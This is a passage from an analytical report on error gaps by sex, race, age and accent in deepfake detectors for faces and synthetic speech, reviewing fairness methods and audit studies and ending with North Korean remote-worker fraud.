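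In Joshi's data, all the real faces under 19, and nearly all those over 50, were still photos, while the fakes were videos. A detector could separate these by telling a photo from a video frame. It could not do this for people aged 19 to 35, because their real and fake items came from the same two video collections. The results therefore do not establish that detectors are now hardest on young adults. Joshi also lists an equal error rate of 100% for children up to 10 alongside a nearly perfect AUC, which is impossible and probably a misprint. The paper gives no false alarm rates by age.

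### Possible causes

One suspected cause, as with liveness checks, is a shortage of some groups in the training data. Trinh and Liu had three people label FaceForensics++ and found that 61.7% of the real videos showed white people and less than 5% showed African or Indian people. The shortage explains their results only partly. White women were the largest group, at 36% of the real videos, but three of the five versions still flagged them clearly more often than white men. Xception also made the fewest errors overall on Indian faces, with or without blended training.

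FairTalking-Bench allows a more direct test. Wu and colleagues trained each of the four detectors on balanced and unbalanced sets of the same size, at two different sizes. $F_{\text{MEO}}$ was lower after balanced training in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.1 points for Adapter at the larger size. The composition of the training data probably matters. But Xception's gap was only 8.3 points after training on a different unbalanced set, less than a third as large, compared with 22.2 after balanced training. With so few real test videos, one training run is weak evidence for or against an effect.

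A group's share of the fakes and the way those fakes were made also matter. About 59% of the FaceForensics++ fakes that Trinh and Liu examined put a face onto someone of another race or sex. These swaps tend to look odd, and they were more common for some groups. The fakes put white women's faces on other white women 60% of the time, but put Asian women's faces on other Asian women only 7% of the time and on white women 61% of the time. A detector trained on such fakes could learn to associate Asian women's features with the flaws of a bad swap, and then flag real images of Asian women as fake.

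The blended images had the same imbalance on a much larger scale, and all three versions trained on them flagged Asian women most, which fits the explanation well. However, Trinh and Liu did not test the explanation by training a version on blends made only within each group, and they caution that the blended images may not be the only cause.

The third suspected cause is skin texture. Lin and colleagues note that generators often produce overly smooth images. A detector that learned to treat smoothness as a sign of fakery might also flag real images of people who have smooth skin, wear make-up or use a phone that softens faces. That could explain why women get more false alarms, but none of these studies tested it by changing only the texture of real photos.

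Ezeakunne and colleagues offer some evidence with heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that most influenced a detector's decision. For two detectors, these parts covered much of the facial skin in real photos. But the maps cover only one picture per group, and they show only where the influential areas were, so colour or lighting could have influenced the decision as easily as texture. The pattern was also similar in every group, so it does not by itself explain why some groups had more false alarms.

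### Do the same groups always fare worst?

| Test | Detectors | Groups with the most false alarms | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Liu | 3, in five versions | Asian women in three versions, African women in one, Indian women in one | 7 to 19 points across eight groups |
| Hazirbas and colleagues | 5 | People with dark skin; women | 42% to 50% of false alarms fell on the third of people with the darkest skin |
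| Lin and colleagues | 12 | Women; light or dark skin (disputed) | 3 to 6 points between women and men |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 | Not reported | 6 to 31 points across eight groups (larger of false alarms and misses) |
| Joshi | 3 | Not reported | Not reported |

The higher rate for women is the most consistent finding. It appears in photos and videos, whether people labeled themselves or software labeled them. However, Xception without blended training flagged women slightly less often than men in three of the four racial groups. No racial group or skin tone consistently fared worst, although white men were never the worst-off group in Trinh and Liu's test.

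The size of a gap depends heavily on the test. Across all of AI-Face, Xception had an $F_{\text{MEO}}$ of 10.5 points for sex and skin tone combined. When Ezeakunne and colleagues tested it on four of the video collections within AI-Face, the figure ranged from 16.8 to 87.5 points. The highest figure may be almost meaningless, because the smallest group in that collection seems to have had only eight images, or a small multiple of eight. Three detectors scored exactly 87.5 on the collection and others scored 12.5 and 37.5, all multiples of 12.5.

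A new generator can change which groups' fakes a detector misses, but it cannot change the detector's false alarm rate if the threshold stays the same, because false alarms depend only on real images. Lin and colleagues tested their 12 detectors on two outside collections of fakes and added up the gaps in false alarms and misses between women and men. The total grew for 11 detectors on one collection and for 10 on the other. Some of that growth probably came from a wider gap in misses.

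Lin and colleagues also tested the detectors on a collection of real videos in which people had stated their own gender. Because the collection contains no fakes, the accuracy gap equals the gap in false alarms. It ranged from 0.6 to 7.6 points, and for nine of the 12 detectors it was smaller than the false-alarm gap on AI-Face. Most gaps appear to have grown in Lin and colleagues' table because it compares these figures with accuracy gaps on AI-Face, where the many fakes dilute the effect of false alarms.

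On FairTalking-Bench, the gap in misses between men and women also depended on the threshold. With its threshold set to allow 0.1% false alarms, FTCN caught 43% of the fakes of men and 31% of those of women. At 1% false alarms, it caught 89% of both. The age groups whose fakes it missed most varied by generator. Lowering the threshold to catch an unfamiliar generator's fakes may also widen the gap in false alarms.

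### Commercial detectors

All the detectors in these studies were research models or contest entries, so the results do not show how large the gaps are in the products that banks and newsrooms buy. Trinh and Liu point out that Microsoft trained its Video Authenticator on FaceForensics++, but they did not test the detector. A product trained on a public dataset could have the same biases as that dataset, or its maker could have removed them with better data.

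Outside testers could find out without access to a product's code or training data, and the Department of Homeland Security's new deepfake tests are one opportunity.

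## Attempts to narrow the gaps in deepfake detectors

Researchers have tried to narrow these gaps by changing how a detector learns, which features it relies on, or how it turns scores into decisions. Several methods work well on new images from the datasets used in training, usually with no loss of accuracy. The gains are smaller and less reliable on other datasets, where even the improved detectors flag a large share of real faces as fake.

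### Training on the worst errors

During training, each image has a loss, a number that grows with the size of the detector's mistake. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which can be low even if the detector fails badly on a small group. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* proposes DAG-FDD (demographic-agnostic fair deepfake detection), which minimises the average of only the largest losses, a quantity known as conditional value-at-risk. For $n$ images with losses $\ell_i$, it minimises

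$$\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \ell_i-\lambda)$$

over the detector's internal settings and the cutoff $\lambda$. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the share of images that count.

Suppose five images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0 and 2.4, which average 0.8. With $\alpha=0.4$, only the two largest losses count. At $\lambda=1.0$, only the last image exceeds the cutoff, by 1.4, so the formula gives $1.0+1.4/2=1.7$. This is the lowest value any cutoff gives, and it equals the average of the two largest losses. Training then uses those two images and ignores the rest. Any group that makes up at least 40% of the images has an average loss of at most 1.7, so the developer doesn't need to know who is in the pictures.

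In the main experiment, on FaceForensics++, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so that guarantee covered only groups that made up at least half of the training images. Black women made up 1.5%, so any benefit to them was an experimental result that the guarantee did not ensure.

A second version, DAW-FDD, uses group labels. It averages the largest losses within each group (the top 90% in the main experiment), then averages the results for the worst half of the groups. A small group therefore counts as much as a large one. The table shows results for the Xception network, with people divided by sex and race into eight groups. The researchers trained the network on FaceForensics++ and also tested it on videos from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, which it had not seen in training.

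| | Ordinary training | DAG-FDD | DAW-FDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++: false alarms | 22.1% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| FaceForensics++: gap in false alarms | 17.9 points | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
| FaceForensics++: fakes caught | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Challenge videos: false alarms | 59.5% | 35.3% | 43.7% |
| Challenge videos: gap in false alarms | 17.2 points | 24.2 points | 21.5 points |
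| Challenge videos: fakes caught | 71.6% | 47.1% | 60.7% |

On familiar data, the false alarm rate for Asian women, the worst-off group, fell from 36.7% to 13.3% with DAG-FDD and 14.5% with DAW-FDD. But DAG-FDD's gap averaged 13.8 points over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 11.9, so a developer who trains it once could get a much larger gap. On the unfamiliar videos, both methods widened the gap.

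The same paper tested the simplest remedy, discarding training images until every group is as small as the smallest. With so little data left, the false alarm rate rose to 50.8% and the gap to 28.9 points. *Data-Driven Fairness Generalization for Deepfake Detection* (2024) instead adds synthetic images to the smaller groups. This avoids discarding data, but Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and Accurate Deepfake Detection*, warn that detectors can learn to rely on the quirks of whichever generator made the extra images.

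### Separating signs of forgery from signs of group

In *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) also found that DAW-FDD's gains did not carry over to a dataset it was not trained on. They suspected that the detector confused features of the person with features of the forgery. Their method, PG-FDD, requires training images labelled by demographic group and forgery method. Separate parts of the network learn to describe the background, the person's group and the signs of forgery. PG-FDD also separates signs specific to one forgery method from signs common to several, and uses only the common ones to decide whether an image is fake.

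PG-FDD keeps the demographic features. Forgers alter the same parts of the face that reveal a person's sex or race, so removing everything related to demographic group could also remove evidence of forgery. PG-FDD recombines the demographic features with the common signs of forgery, then trains the final classifier with a two-level loss similar to DAW-FDD's. It also favours settings where a small change barely affects the loss, since these tend to work better on new data.

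*Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2025) removes some features from an ordinary detector, then trains it further. The method ranks the channels in the detector's last convolutional layer by how closely images of the same group cluster together in each, and cuts those with the tightest clusters. Cutting 2% of the channels worked best. The further training pushes each group's scores for real images towards the distribution for all real images, and does the same for fakes. In the invented example from the first section, this would move group B's curve onto group A's.

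Ding and colleagues trained all these methods on FaceForensics++ with the Xception network. The table gives $F_{\text{FPR}}$, the sum of the deviations of each group's false alarm rate from the overall rate, with groups defined by sex and race. Google and its sister company Jigsaw released DFD, a collection of videos of paid actors.

| Test collection | Ordinary training | DAG-FDD | DAW-FDD | PG-FDD | Decoupling |
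|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 36.0 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| Challenge videos (unseen) | 53.4 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 37.4 |
| Celeb-DF (unseen) | 27.4 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 23.7 | 23.3 |
| DFD (unseen) | 35.1 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 28.0 | 27.3 |

PG-FDD reduced the disparity by three quarters on familiar data, but by only 13% to 40% on the unseen collections. The newer method did about as well as PG-FDD on two of those and worse on the third. In Ding and colleagues' results, PG-FDD's AUC is higher than that of ordinary training on all four collections and only slightly lower than that of their method, although they state that PG-FDD sacrifices accuracy.

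The second row conflicts with the original DAG-FDD paper, which used the same network and two collections. In that paper, $F_{\text{FPR}}$ rose from 30.7 to 49.3 with DAG-FDD, while Ding and colleagues found that it fell from 53.4 to 45.3. One test on an unfamiliar collection is therefore not enough to show whether a method helps or harms.

Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* that making a detector fairer can itself improve its performance on unfamiliar fakes. Their method, DAID, gives small groups more weight and aligns the features of different groups. Brown and Russell tested it on a forgery method absent from the training data. AUC rose from 58% to 62% with one network and stayed at 52% with another, which is weak support for the claim.

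### Features that hold across groups

In October 2026, Ezeakunne and colleagues proposed Intersectional Invariant Learning. It divides people into six groups by sex and by light, medium or dark skin, and samples the groups evenly during training. For each batch of images, the program first sorts the six groups into clusters whose losses differ as much as possible. It then trains the detector to minimise

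$$\sum_k L_k+\lambda_{\text{IRM}}\sum_k\left(\left.\frac{dL_k(w f)}{dw}\right|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

along with two other penalties. Here $L_k$ is the loss in cluster $k$, $f$ is the detector's output and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. If stronger or weaker scores would suit one cluster better, its loss has a slope at $w=1$, and the formula penalises that slope. The penalty is zero only when the same scale is right for every cluster. The other two penalties apply when groups differ in their average scores, one for real images and one for all images.

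The detector's results on the AI-Face benchmark are the best so far. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of real faces, compared with 11.0% for PG-FDD and 13.0% for Xception with ordinary training. $F_{\text{MEO}}$, the larger of the gaps in false alarms and misses, was 1.5 points across the six groups, compared with 9.6 for PG-FDD and 10.5 for Xception. Its AUC of 99.4% was also the highest of the 11 detectors. The gap between age groups was 1.1 points, down from 27.9 with ordinary Xception, although the method does not use age labels.

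The method probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because the rival detectors were ready-made versions from the benchmark, trained under different conditions. In a smaller experiment, Ezeakunne and colleagues trained every version on the same 50,000 images. The full method reduced false alarms from 12.2% to 9.2%, a much smaller drop than in the main comparison, and $F_{\text{MEO}}$ from 17.2 to 6.5 points. When they kept the penalties for unequal scores but dropped the penalty in the formula, the detector labelled every image fake, so its false alarm rates were equal across groups at 100%.

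They also seem to have used the test images to choose the final version of the detector. The fairness score they give for that version, 6.09, is exactly the sum of their published test results. The next version scored 6.35, so this probably made little difference.

A larger concern is that the false alarm rate exceeded 2.5% on four video collections within AI-Face, ranging from 6.6% to 13.1%. $F_{\text{MEO}}$ on these collections ranged from 5.6 to 24.1 points. The detector was trained on other images from all four collections, so even these figures do not show how it would perform on an unfamiliar collection or generator.

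Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *FairReL*, on collections it had not been trained on. Released in August, FairReL builds on CLIP, a large network already trained on pictures and captions. It freezes nearly all of CLIP and trains only a tiny part of each weight matrix in the attention layers. One penalty acts on a map of facial features, split into seven bands from coarse patterns to fine detail. A simple classifier identified a person's group with 49% accuracy from the coarsest band and 25% from the finest (chance would be 17%). Fine detail was better for detecting forgery, with an AUC of 91% compared with 71% for coarse patterns. The penalty therefore concentrates on the bands where the groups differ most and leaves the evidence of forgery mostly intact.

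A second penalty, on the newly trained part of the network, brings the groups' average features closer together, separately for real and fake images. When the penalty was applied to real and fake images together, AUC on Celeb-DF fell from 80.6% to 77.3%, presumably because it also made the features of real and fake faces more alike.

Lu and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++, set the threshold to catch 90% of fakes there, and then used the same threshold on three unseen collections. The last column is calculated from the detection rates and balanced accuracy they report.

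| Unseen collection | $F_{\text{MEO}}$ without the penalties | $F_{\text{MEO}}$ with FairReL | AUC with FairReL | Real faces FairReL wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 13.4 points | 7.0 points | 80.6% | about 36% |
| DFD | 15.1 points | 9.0 points | 86.1% | about 30% |
| Challenge videos | 40.3 points | 30.0 points | 66.3% | about 37% |

FairReL narrowed the gap on all three and raised AUC by one to two points. This is the best evidence that a fairness gain can carry over to unfamiliar data, although Celeb-DF has only 30 test images of Black women, so one image can change that group's rate by more than three points. But a bank could not use a detector that rejects about a third of its honest customers, even if it rejected every group at the same rate.

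### Correcting a finished detector

The methods so far require training the detector, which a bank that has bought a finished product usually cannot do. In June 2026, Brown and Russell proposed three ways to adjust the detector's output instead. The main one, Face-Feature Tuning (FFT), uses a small network to calculate a new score from the detector's score and 512 numbers describing the face, which come from a face-matching network. Similar-looking faces have similar numbers, so the small network can learn to lower the score for types of face that the detector tends to rate too high. FFT needs a representative set of real and fake images, but no demographic labels.

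A second method, FF-Max, gives each demographic group its own threshold, chosen to maximize the lowest accuracy of any group. The table shows results for Xception with 14 groups, first on OpenForensics (a collection of altered photos) and then on the forgery method left out of training.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst group | Gap in false alarms | Gap in fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForensics: unadjusted | 94.9% | 92.9% | 5.3 points | 15.4 points |
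| OpenForensics: FFT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 6.3 points | 14.0 points |
| OpenForensics: FF-Max | 92.7% | 87.0% | 18.7 points | 42.1 points |
| Unseen forgery: unadjusted | 41.4% | 31.2% | 34.6 points | 23.7 points |
| Unseen forgery: FFT | 63.9% | 42.0% | 41.2 points | 55.2 points |
| Unseen forgery: FF-Max | 51.7% | 37.5% | 70.7 points | 77.8 points |

FFT improved accuracy, including for the worst-off group, but widened the false-alarm gap in both tests, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the framework consistently reduces the gaps. With a smaller network, FFT narrowed the false-alarm gap from 5.7 to 5.4 points on OpenForensics and from 65 to 40 points on the unseen forgery. But AUC on that forgery was at most 60% with either network, so the detectors could barely tell real from fake.

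A developer who can retrain the detector would do better with DAG-FDD. In the same OpenForensics test, it reached 97.1% accuracy with a false-alarm gap of only 2.1 points.

FF-Max is meant to help the worst-off group, but on OpenForensics it made that group worse off. It could have given every group the same threshold, so it should have done no harm on the images used to set the thresholds. It most likely fitted chance patterns in small groups, and these patterns did not recur in the test images. The third method, FF-Discover, avoids demographic labels by setting a threshold for each cluster of similar faces. With Xception on OpenForensics, it reduced accuracy in all 14 groups.

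### A separate threshold for each group

With enough data, setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise false alarm rates exactly. In the invented example from the first section, this gives both groups a rate of 3%. But if attacks get the same scores whichever group they imitate, the software misses 1.7% of attacks under A's threshold and 5.3% under B's, so members of B are easier to impersonate.

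The trade-off disappears if fakes of B also score half a point higher than fakes of A. The software then misses 1.7% of attacks on each group. Something similar seems to have happened with African faces in Trinh and Liu's tests. An operator should therefore compare the groups' scores for both real and fake images before setting separate thresholds.

The app also needs each person's group to apply the right threshold. Users can report their group, but this is sensitive data and the law may restrict collecting it. Software can instead infer the group from the picture, but it will sometimes be wrong. A member of B misclassified as a member of A would face the stricter threshold and an 8.4% risk of a false alarm.

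An attacker could exploit the more lenient threshold. If the app asks for the user's group, the attacker can lie. If software guesses the group, the attacker can change the lighting or alter the fake until the guess is B, or choose victims from B. In the example, an attacker with ten independent tries would succeed at least once 16% of the time under A's threshold and 42% of the time under B's. A limit on attempts would reduce the danger but would also hurt honest people who need several tries.

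FairReL and Intersectional Invariant Learning avoid these problems because they use group labels only during training and apply one threshold to everyone. FFT doesn't require a person's group either, but it adjusts the score according to what the face looks like, so an attacker could search for a face that gets a favourable adjustment.

### Equal error rates and equally reliable flags

Even with equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates, a flag can be much stronger evidence against a member of one group than against a member of another. If fakes make up a share $p$ of a group's images, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

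$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a detector has a 3% false alarm rate and a 2% miss rate for both group A and group B, but fakes make up 1% of group A's images and 10% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes among 10,000 images | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 98 | 980 |
| Real images flagged | 297 | 270 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 78% |

To make flags equally likely to be correct in both groups without changing the miss rates, the operator would have to cut A's false alarms from 297 to 27. A's false alarm rate would then be about 0.3%, an eleventh of B's. A detector that catches some fakes cannot have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates across the two groups unless fakes are equally common in both or it never raises a false alarm. Better training can reduce errors, but it cannot remove this conflict while any false alarms remain.

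The false alarm rate matters most to an honest applicant because it is their risk of being wrongly flagged. Staff who review flagged cases also need to know how often flags are correct, and would be wrong to give a flag on a member of A the same weight as a flag on a member of B. But the share of flags that are correct changes whenever attackers change their targets, and a more lenient threshold for B might attract more fakes of B. False alarm rates are more practical to equalise because an operator can measure them using only real images, without knowing how common fakes are.

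## Error gaps in detectors of synthetic speech

Whether detectors of synthetic speech make more errors on women or men depends on the detector and its training data. In most tests of deepfake detectors for faces, by contrast, women get more false alarms than men. The largest published gaps for speech are between accents, but they come from a single 2024 audit of detectors that wrongly flagged a large share of all speakers.

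### Cues in a voice recording

A speech detector receives a short recording, often cut to about four seconds, and returns a score. Some detectors analyse the sound wave directly. Others use a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Many start from a large network, such as Wav2Vec2 or WavLM, that has learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes two uses for synthetic speech detectors: warning a human listener and protecting systems that recognise customers by voice. Such a system compares the caller's voice with a stored one, while the detector decides only whether the voice is real. Face matching and liveness checks divide the work in the same way.

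According to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), speech generators reproduce vowels well but have more trouble with the bursts in "p" and "t", the hiss of "s" and "f", and nasal sounds such as "m". *Evince the artifacts of Spoof Speech* (2022) discusses unnatural silences as another possible sign of synthetic speech, and *TIMIT-TTS* (2022) lists odd rhythm and missing emotion.

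Recordings of real people also vary in the features that detectors use to identify synthetic speech. An accent changes how someone pronounces consonants, and a stutter adds pauses and stretched sounds. Age can alter pitch and rhythm, and a phone line removes high frequencies that carry much of the hiss in "s". These are plausible reasons for false alarms, but few experiments isolate any of them.

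In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), background noise raised one detector's equal error rate from 0.8% to 16.2%, and adding noise to the training data cut it to 2.6%. People who have to call from noisy places could face more errors even if the software treats all voices alike.

### FairSSD and the gap between accents

In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. They used about 900,000 genuine English recordings that volunteers had made for Mozilla's Common Voice project and labelled with their sex, age and accent. To compare accents, they included only speakers in their twenties.

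Each detector's threshold was set on ASVspoof 2019, at the point where its false alarm and miss rates were equal. At that threshold, four of the six detectors flagged 85% to 100% of the genuine recordings of Americans in their twenties as fake. Differences between groups mean little when a detector rejects nearly everyone, so the table gives false alarm rates for the most accurate detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST. The rates are shown at the equal-error threshold and at a more lenient one, which let through 8% of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019.

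| Accent | Women, balanced | Women, lenient | Men, balanced | Men, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 0.9% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| US | 29.3% | 2.3% | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| British | 33.9% | 4.7% | 26.8% | 2.8% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 3.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 27.5% | 55.1% | 6.8% |

South Asian speakers of both sexes had the highest false alarm rates at both thresholds. The lenient threshold roughly halved the gap between South Asian and Canadian women, from 52 percentage points to 27, but raised the ratio of their rates from 3.4 to 30. It almost eliminated the gap between Australian and American women.

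Yadav and colleagues conclude that detectors are generally biased against South Asian and Australian accents. The conclusion about Australian accents is weak, since Australian men had the fewest false alarms of any group of men in the table. Yadav and colleagues suggest that US accents dominate the training data, but this doesn't explain why Canadian women did better than American women.

The table's figures are also based on the number of recordings, not the number of speakers. Each group of women has 4,900 recordings, and a few prolific volunteers with similar microphones could have supplied many of them. Repeating the test five times with new random samples produced almost the same results, but every sample came from the same pool of volunteers. A new test with a known number of speakers, all using the same equipment, would show how much of the gap comes from accent.

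The stuttering results have a similar weakness. The six detectors had an average equal error rate of 36.3% when the genuine speech came from podcasts with people who stutter, compared with 5.3% on the laboratory speech in ASVspoof 2019. But the detectors also did badly on fluent volunteers. Only Wav2Vec2-AASIST did clearly worse on people who stutter than on fluent Americans in their twenties. At the balanced threshold, it flagged 70% of the stuttering recordings as synthetic, compared with 27% to 29% for the fluent speakers. At the lenient threshold, it flagged 25%, compared with 2% to 3%. Podcast sound may account for some of that difference.

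There seems to be no newer audit of error rates by accent or speech impairment. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (2026) uses accent as a cue for detection, which makes such an audit more pressing.

### Why the gap between men and women reverses

Yadav and colleagues report that most detectors wrongly flagged men more often than women. PS3DT, for example, wrongly flagged 75% of American men in their twenties and 52% of the women. Wav2Vec2-AASIST, however, wrongly flagged women slightly more often among people in their twenties and thirties, and men more often among people in their sixties (29% of men against 17% of women).

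Most later studies give only equal error rates, which combine false alarms and misses. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 with five trained on the CodecFake collection. The two sets had four designs in common. All five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 did worse on women, by 0.5 to 12.6 percentage points, while all five trained on CodecFake did worse on men, by 0.3 to 4.7 points.

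El Kheir and colleagues blame the gender balance of the training data, since women's voices account for 81% of CodecFake. But the two collections also contain different kinds of fakes, so the share of women is not the only difference between them.

In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 models on recordings from ASVspoof 5, a newer collection with 32 types of attack. They varied only the mix of men and women, from all women to all men. The sex with less training data had the higher error rate for 31 of the 32 attacks. This is the best evidence that the training mix can determine which sex the detectors misjudge more often. Some speakers may appear in both the training and test recordings, so the gaps could differ for unfamiliar voices.

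Balancing the data nearly removed the gap for models that used spectrograms but left most of it in models built on WavLM. Fursule and colleagues attribute this to what WavLM had learned about male and female voices before they trained it to detect fakes. A developer who starts from a pretrained network like WavLM may therefore inherit a gap that balanced data cannot remove.

The training collection doesn't always predict whether men or women will have the higher error rate, either. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) tested five finished detectors on recordings of 25 men and 25 women from the European Parliament. Four had higher equal error rates for men, including both trained on ASVspoof 2019, the collection that had put women at a disadvantage in *DeepFense*. Most differences were small, such as 7.4% for men and 6.8% for women, but one detector's rates were 15.4% and 11.7%.

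### A possible mix-up in the false alarm rates

*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) reports separate error rates for each sex on ASVspoof 5, but the labels appear to be swapped for four of its five detectors. The paper defines fakes as the positive class, yet its figures for those detectors imply that positives make up about 20% of women's recordings, which is the share of genuine speech in the collection. The reported false positive rate would then be the miss rate.

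If so, the real false alarm rates are as follows:

| Features the detector uses | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-Q transform (a spectrogram with musical spacing) | 52.6% | 64.0% |
| Ordinary spectrogram | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| WavLM | 45.7% | 48.9% |

The paper reports more false alarms for women with three of these detectors, but the corrected figures show more for men. The figures for the fifth detector, AASIST, are inconsistent with each other under either reading. The paper reports that AASIST's false positive rate is 7.8 points higher for men, while *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) reports that it is higher for women by the same amount.

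The second paper also tests separate thresholds for men and women. These cut the reported false alarm gap from 7.8 to 3.6 points for AASIST and from 5.4 to 1.4 for a detector built on Wav2Vec2. If the labels are swapped in these results too, the gap that narrowed was in missed fakes, and the effect on honest speakers is unknown.

An equal error rate is measured at whichever threshold balances a group's two error rates, so moving the operating threshold cannot change it. In the invented example from the first section, group A's equal error rate is 2.3% and group B's is 4.0% wherever the operator sets the threshold. This explains why Fursule and colleagues, in their study of training mixes, found that six ways of adjusting thresholds all left the gap in equal error rates at 1.317 points. They take this result as proof that only retraining can correct the problem, but separate thresholds can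 still equalise the false alarm rates, which would help honest callers in the worse-off group.

### Age and language

Yadav and colleagues conclude that teenagers and people in their sixties get the most false alarms. The evidence is somewhat stronger for teenagers than for people in their sixties. At the lenient threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged 12.8% of teenage girls but only 0.6% of women in their sixties, the lowest rate for any female age group. At the balanced threshold, PS3DT did almost the opposite, flagging women in their sixties most often (64%) and women in their thirties least often (42%).

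That audit left out people over 70 because it had too few recordings of them. In the European Parliament recordings, the over-70s had the highest equal error rate with four of the five detectors. One detector's rate was 16.7% for them and 9.2% for speakers aged 20 to 39. Staněk and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fakes of older people are harder to catch, so the result is weak evidence that older people get more false alarms. The 50 speakers were also divided into five age groups, so a few unusual voices could have had a large effect.

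Detectors often do worse in languages missing from their training data. *SpeechFake* (2025) describes models trained on English and Chinese that made more errors in other languages, especially French and Hindi early in training. Starting from a network pretrained on many languages reduced this gap. In *HQ-MPSD* (2025), which covers recordings with only some words faked, the best detector had an equal error rate of 0.3% in English, but leading detectors performed poorly in seven languages they had not been trained on.

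Training a detector on several languages can improve its accuracy in a language it was not trained on. *SPADE* (2026) reports an error rate of 8.9% for finding the faked parts of Japanese recordings after training on five other languages, compared with 12% to 29% after training on only one of the five.

No language is hardest for every detector. German was difficult for all the detectors that El Kheir and colleagues trained on CodecFake, with equal error rates of 29% to 36%. But the rate for Irish was about 6% with some of their designs and 43% with another. *BabelFake* (2026), a test of video with sound in five languages, also found no language consistently harder.

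All these language results combine false alarms and misses. Staněk and colleagues analysed genuine and fake speech separately and found significant differences between languages only for the fakes. Speakers of some languages may therefore be easier to impersonate but no more likely to have their genuine speech flagged as fake. However, the test had only ten speakers and 250 genuine recordings per language, too few to rule out a moderate gap in false alarms.

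### Screening callers

A bank or call centre can run a detector during a call and ask the caller for more proof of identity if it flags the voice. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, tested a detector meant for this use. They work for Resemble AI, which makes the detector, and for the phone company Deutsche Telekom.

Native speakers of US English recorded 5,120 genuine clips, and eight voice-cloning programs produced the same number of fakes. The detector classified 98.3% of all the clips correctly.

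| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Men | 97.9% |
| Women | 98.7% |
| Under 40 | 98.5% |
| 40 and over | 98.0% |
| Eastern US | 98.7% |
| Western US | 97.7% |

Müller and colleagues show with 99% confidence that accuracy differs by no more than two percentage points between any two groups, and conclude that the detector doesn't favour or penalise any group. But accuracy understates the gap in false alarms, as it does with face detectors. The detector flagged about 3% of genuine clips and missed about 0.5% of fakes, so most of its errors were false alarms.

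The paper gives no false alarm rates by group, but its figures allow an estimate. If the missed fakes were spread evenly across groups, the detector flagged just under 4% of genuine clips from men and just over 2% of those from women. The rates for western and eastern speakers would be about 4% and 2%. Gaps that size would fail the paper's two-point test if the test were applied to genuine clips alone.

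The speakers were aged 20 to 55, and the clips were high-quality stereo recordings. The test therefore provides little evidence about the callers for whom the other studies raise the most concern: older people, people with foreign accents, people who stutter and anyone on a poor line.

As with liveness checks, most of the callers a detector flags will be honest if fake calls are rare. It is unclear whether any bank or call centre has published error rates by group for its own callers. A bank or call centre could measure them by running the detector on calls from customers whose identity staff had confirmed in another way, then comparing false alarm rates by age, sex, accent and type of phone line.

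## Checks on job applicants and platform workers

When a bank's detector wrongly flags a caller's voice, the caller can often prove their identity another way. A job applicant who is wrongly flagged may never hear back, and a courier may lose access to the app that provides their work.

### Why employers look for fake applicants

North Korean IT workers have posed as Americans to get remote jobs, and their pay helps fund the North Korean government. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped such workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies. The workers used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, and the scheme brought in more than $5 million. The Wangs ran "laptop farms", which received the laptops employers sent to new staff and made the staff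 appear to be in the United States. National Law Review's *DOJ’s Big Win in North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) reports that the two received prison terms of 108 and 92 months in April 2026.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports two similar cases, which brought the number of American laptop farmers sentenced in five months to eight. An FBI official quoted by the Justice Department has asked companies to vet remote workers more carefully. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security firm Nisos had infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in job interviews.

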